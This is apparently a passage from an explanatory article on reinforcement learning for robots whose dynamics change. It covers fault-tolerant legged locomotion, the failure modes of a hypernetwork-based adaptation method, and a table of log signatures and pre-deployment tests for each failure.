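A severe leg failure may require a completely different gait. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) compares specialised policies with a single PPO policy in four conditions: no failure, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs, which force the robot to drag its body. The tests do not include a front and a hind leg failing together.

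An agent can identify a change in dynamics correctly but too late. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adds a forecast of the inferred context ten updates ahead, which a monitor uses to judge whether the agent can adapt in time.

### How DMA\*-SH can fail even when the mode is familiar

Benad and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their method's dynamics model can spread to control, especially when the dynamics change quickly. Because the hypernetwork learns only from prediction, a wrong dynamics model can also give the policy wrong adapter weights, and reward cannot correct them. Letting the policy's loss change the hypernetwork did not solve this, as returns fell to nearly zero on the non-overlapping tasks tested.

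The second limit concerns contexts that change the reward, because the encoder's window contains states, actions and changes of state, but no rewards. If two contexts have identical physics but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, the prediction loss does not train the encoder to separate them. The policy then has to compromise between the two goals, much as a memoryless policy does between motor directions when the direction is unknown.

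The third is the size of the hypernetwork, which cannot express the necessary changes if it is too small and can overfit if it is too large. The adapter's narrow layer, with 32 units, imposes a related limit. A simple construction needs two units to reverse each motor command, one for positive values and one for negative, so 32 units are enough for only 16 motors. Training may find a solution that uses fewer units, but success on benchmark robots with six motors or fewer is weak evidence that the adapter would work on a humanoid with thirty.

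### Signs in the logs and tests before deployment

Any of these failures can lower the reward, so to tell them apart an engineer also needs to log commands, measured movements, prediction errors and the inferred context at every step.

| Failure | What the logs would show | Test before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar mode | Prediction error stays high all episode, even if one mode has a probability near 1 | Leave one mode out of training, then test on it |
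| Change mid-episode | Prediction error jumps, and the inferred context settles only later | Switch modes at random steps and plot reward against time since the switch |
| Wrong controller convention | Commands look normal, but the robot consistently moves in the wrong direction | Move each channel slightly and compare the movement with the expected one |
| Unexpected delay | Movements match commands from several steps earlier, often with oscillation | Add delays of one to four steps while supplying the correct convention |
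| Weak or jammed motor | The command stays at its limit while the joint remains short of its target | Inject faults into each joint at random times, then into pairs of joints |
| Dynamics model error | The inferred context varies although the physics is constant | Replace the inferred context with one averaged over reliable windows |
| Changed reward | Prediction error is normal but reward is low | Change the goal while keeping the physics fixed |
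| Hypernetwork too small or too large | Prediction error is high even in training contexts, or low there and high in new ones | Repeat training with several hypernetwork and adapter sizes |
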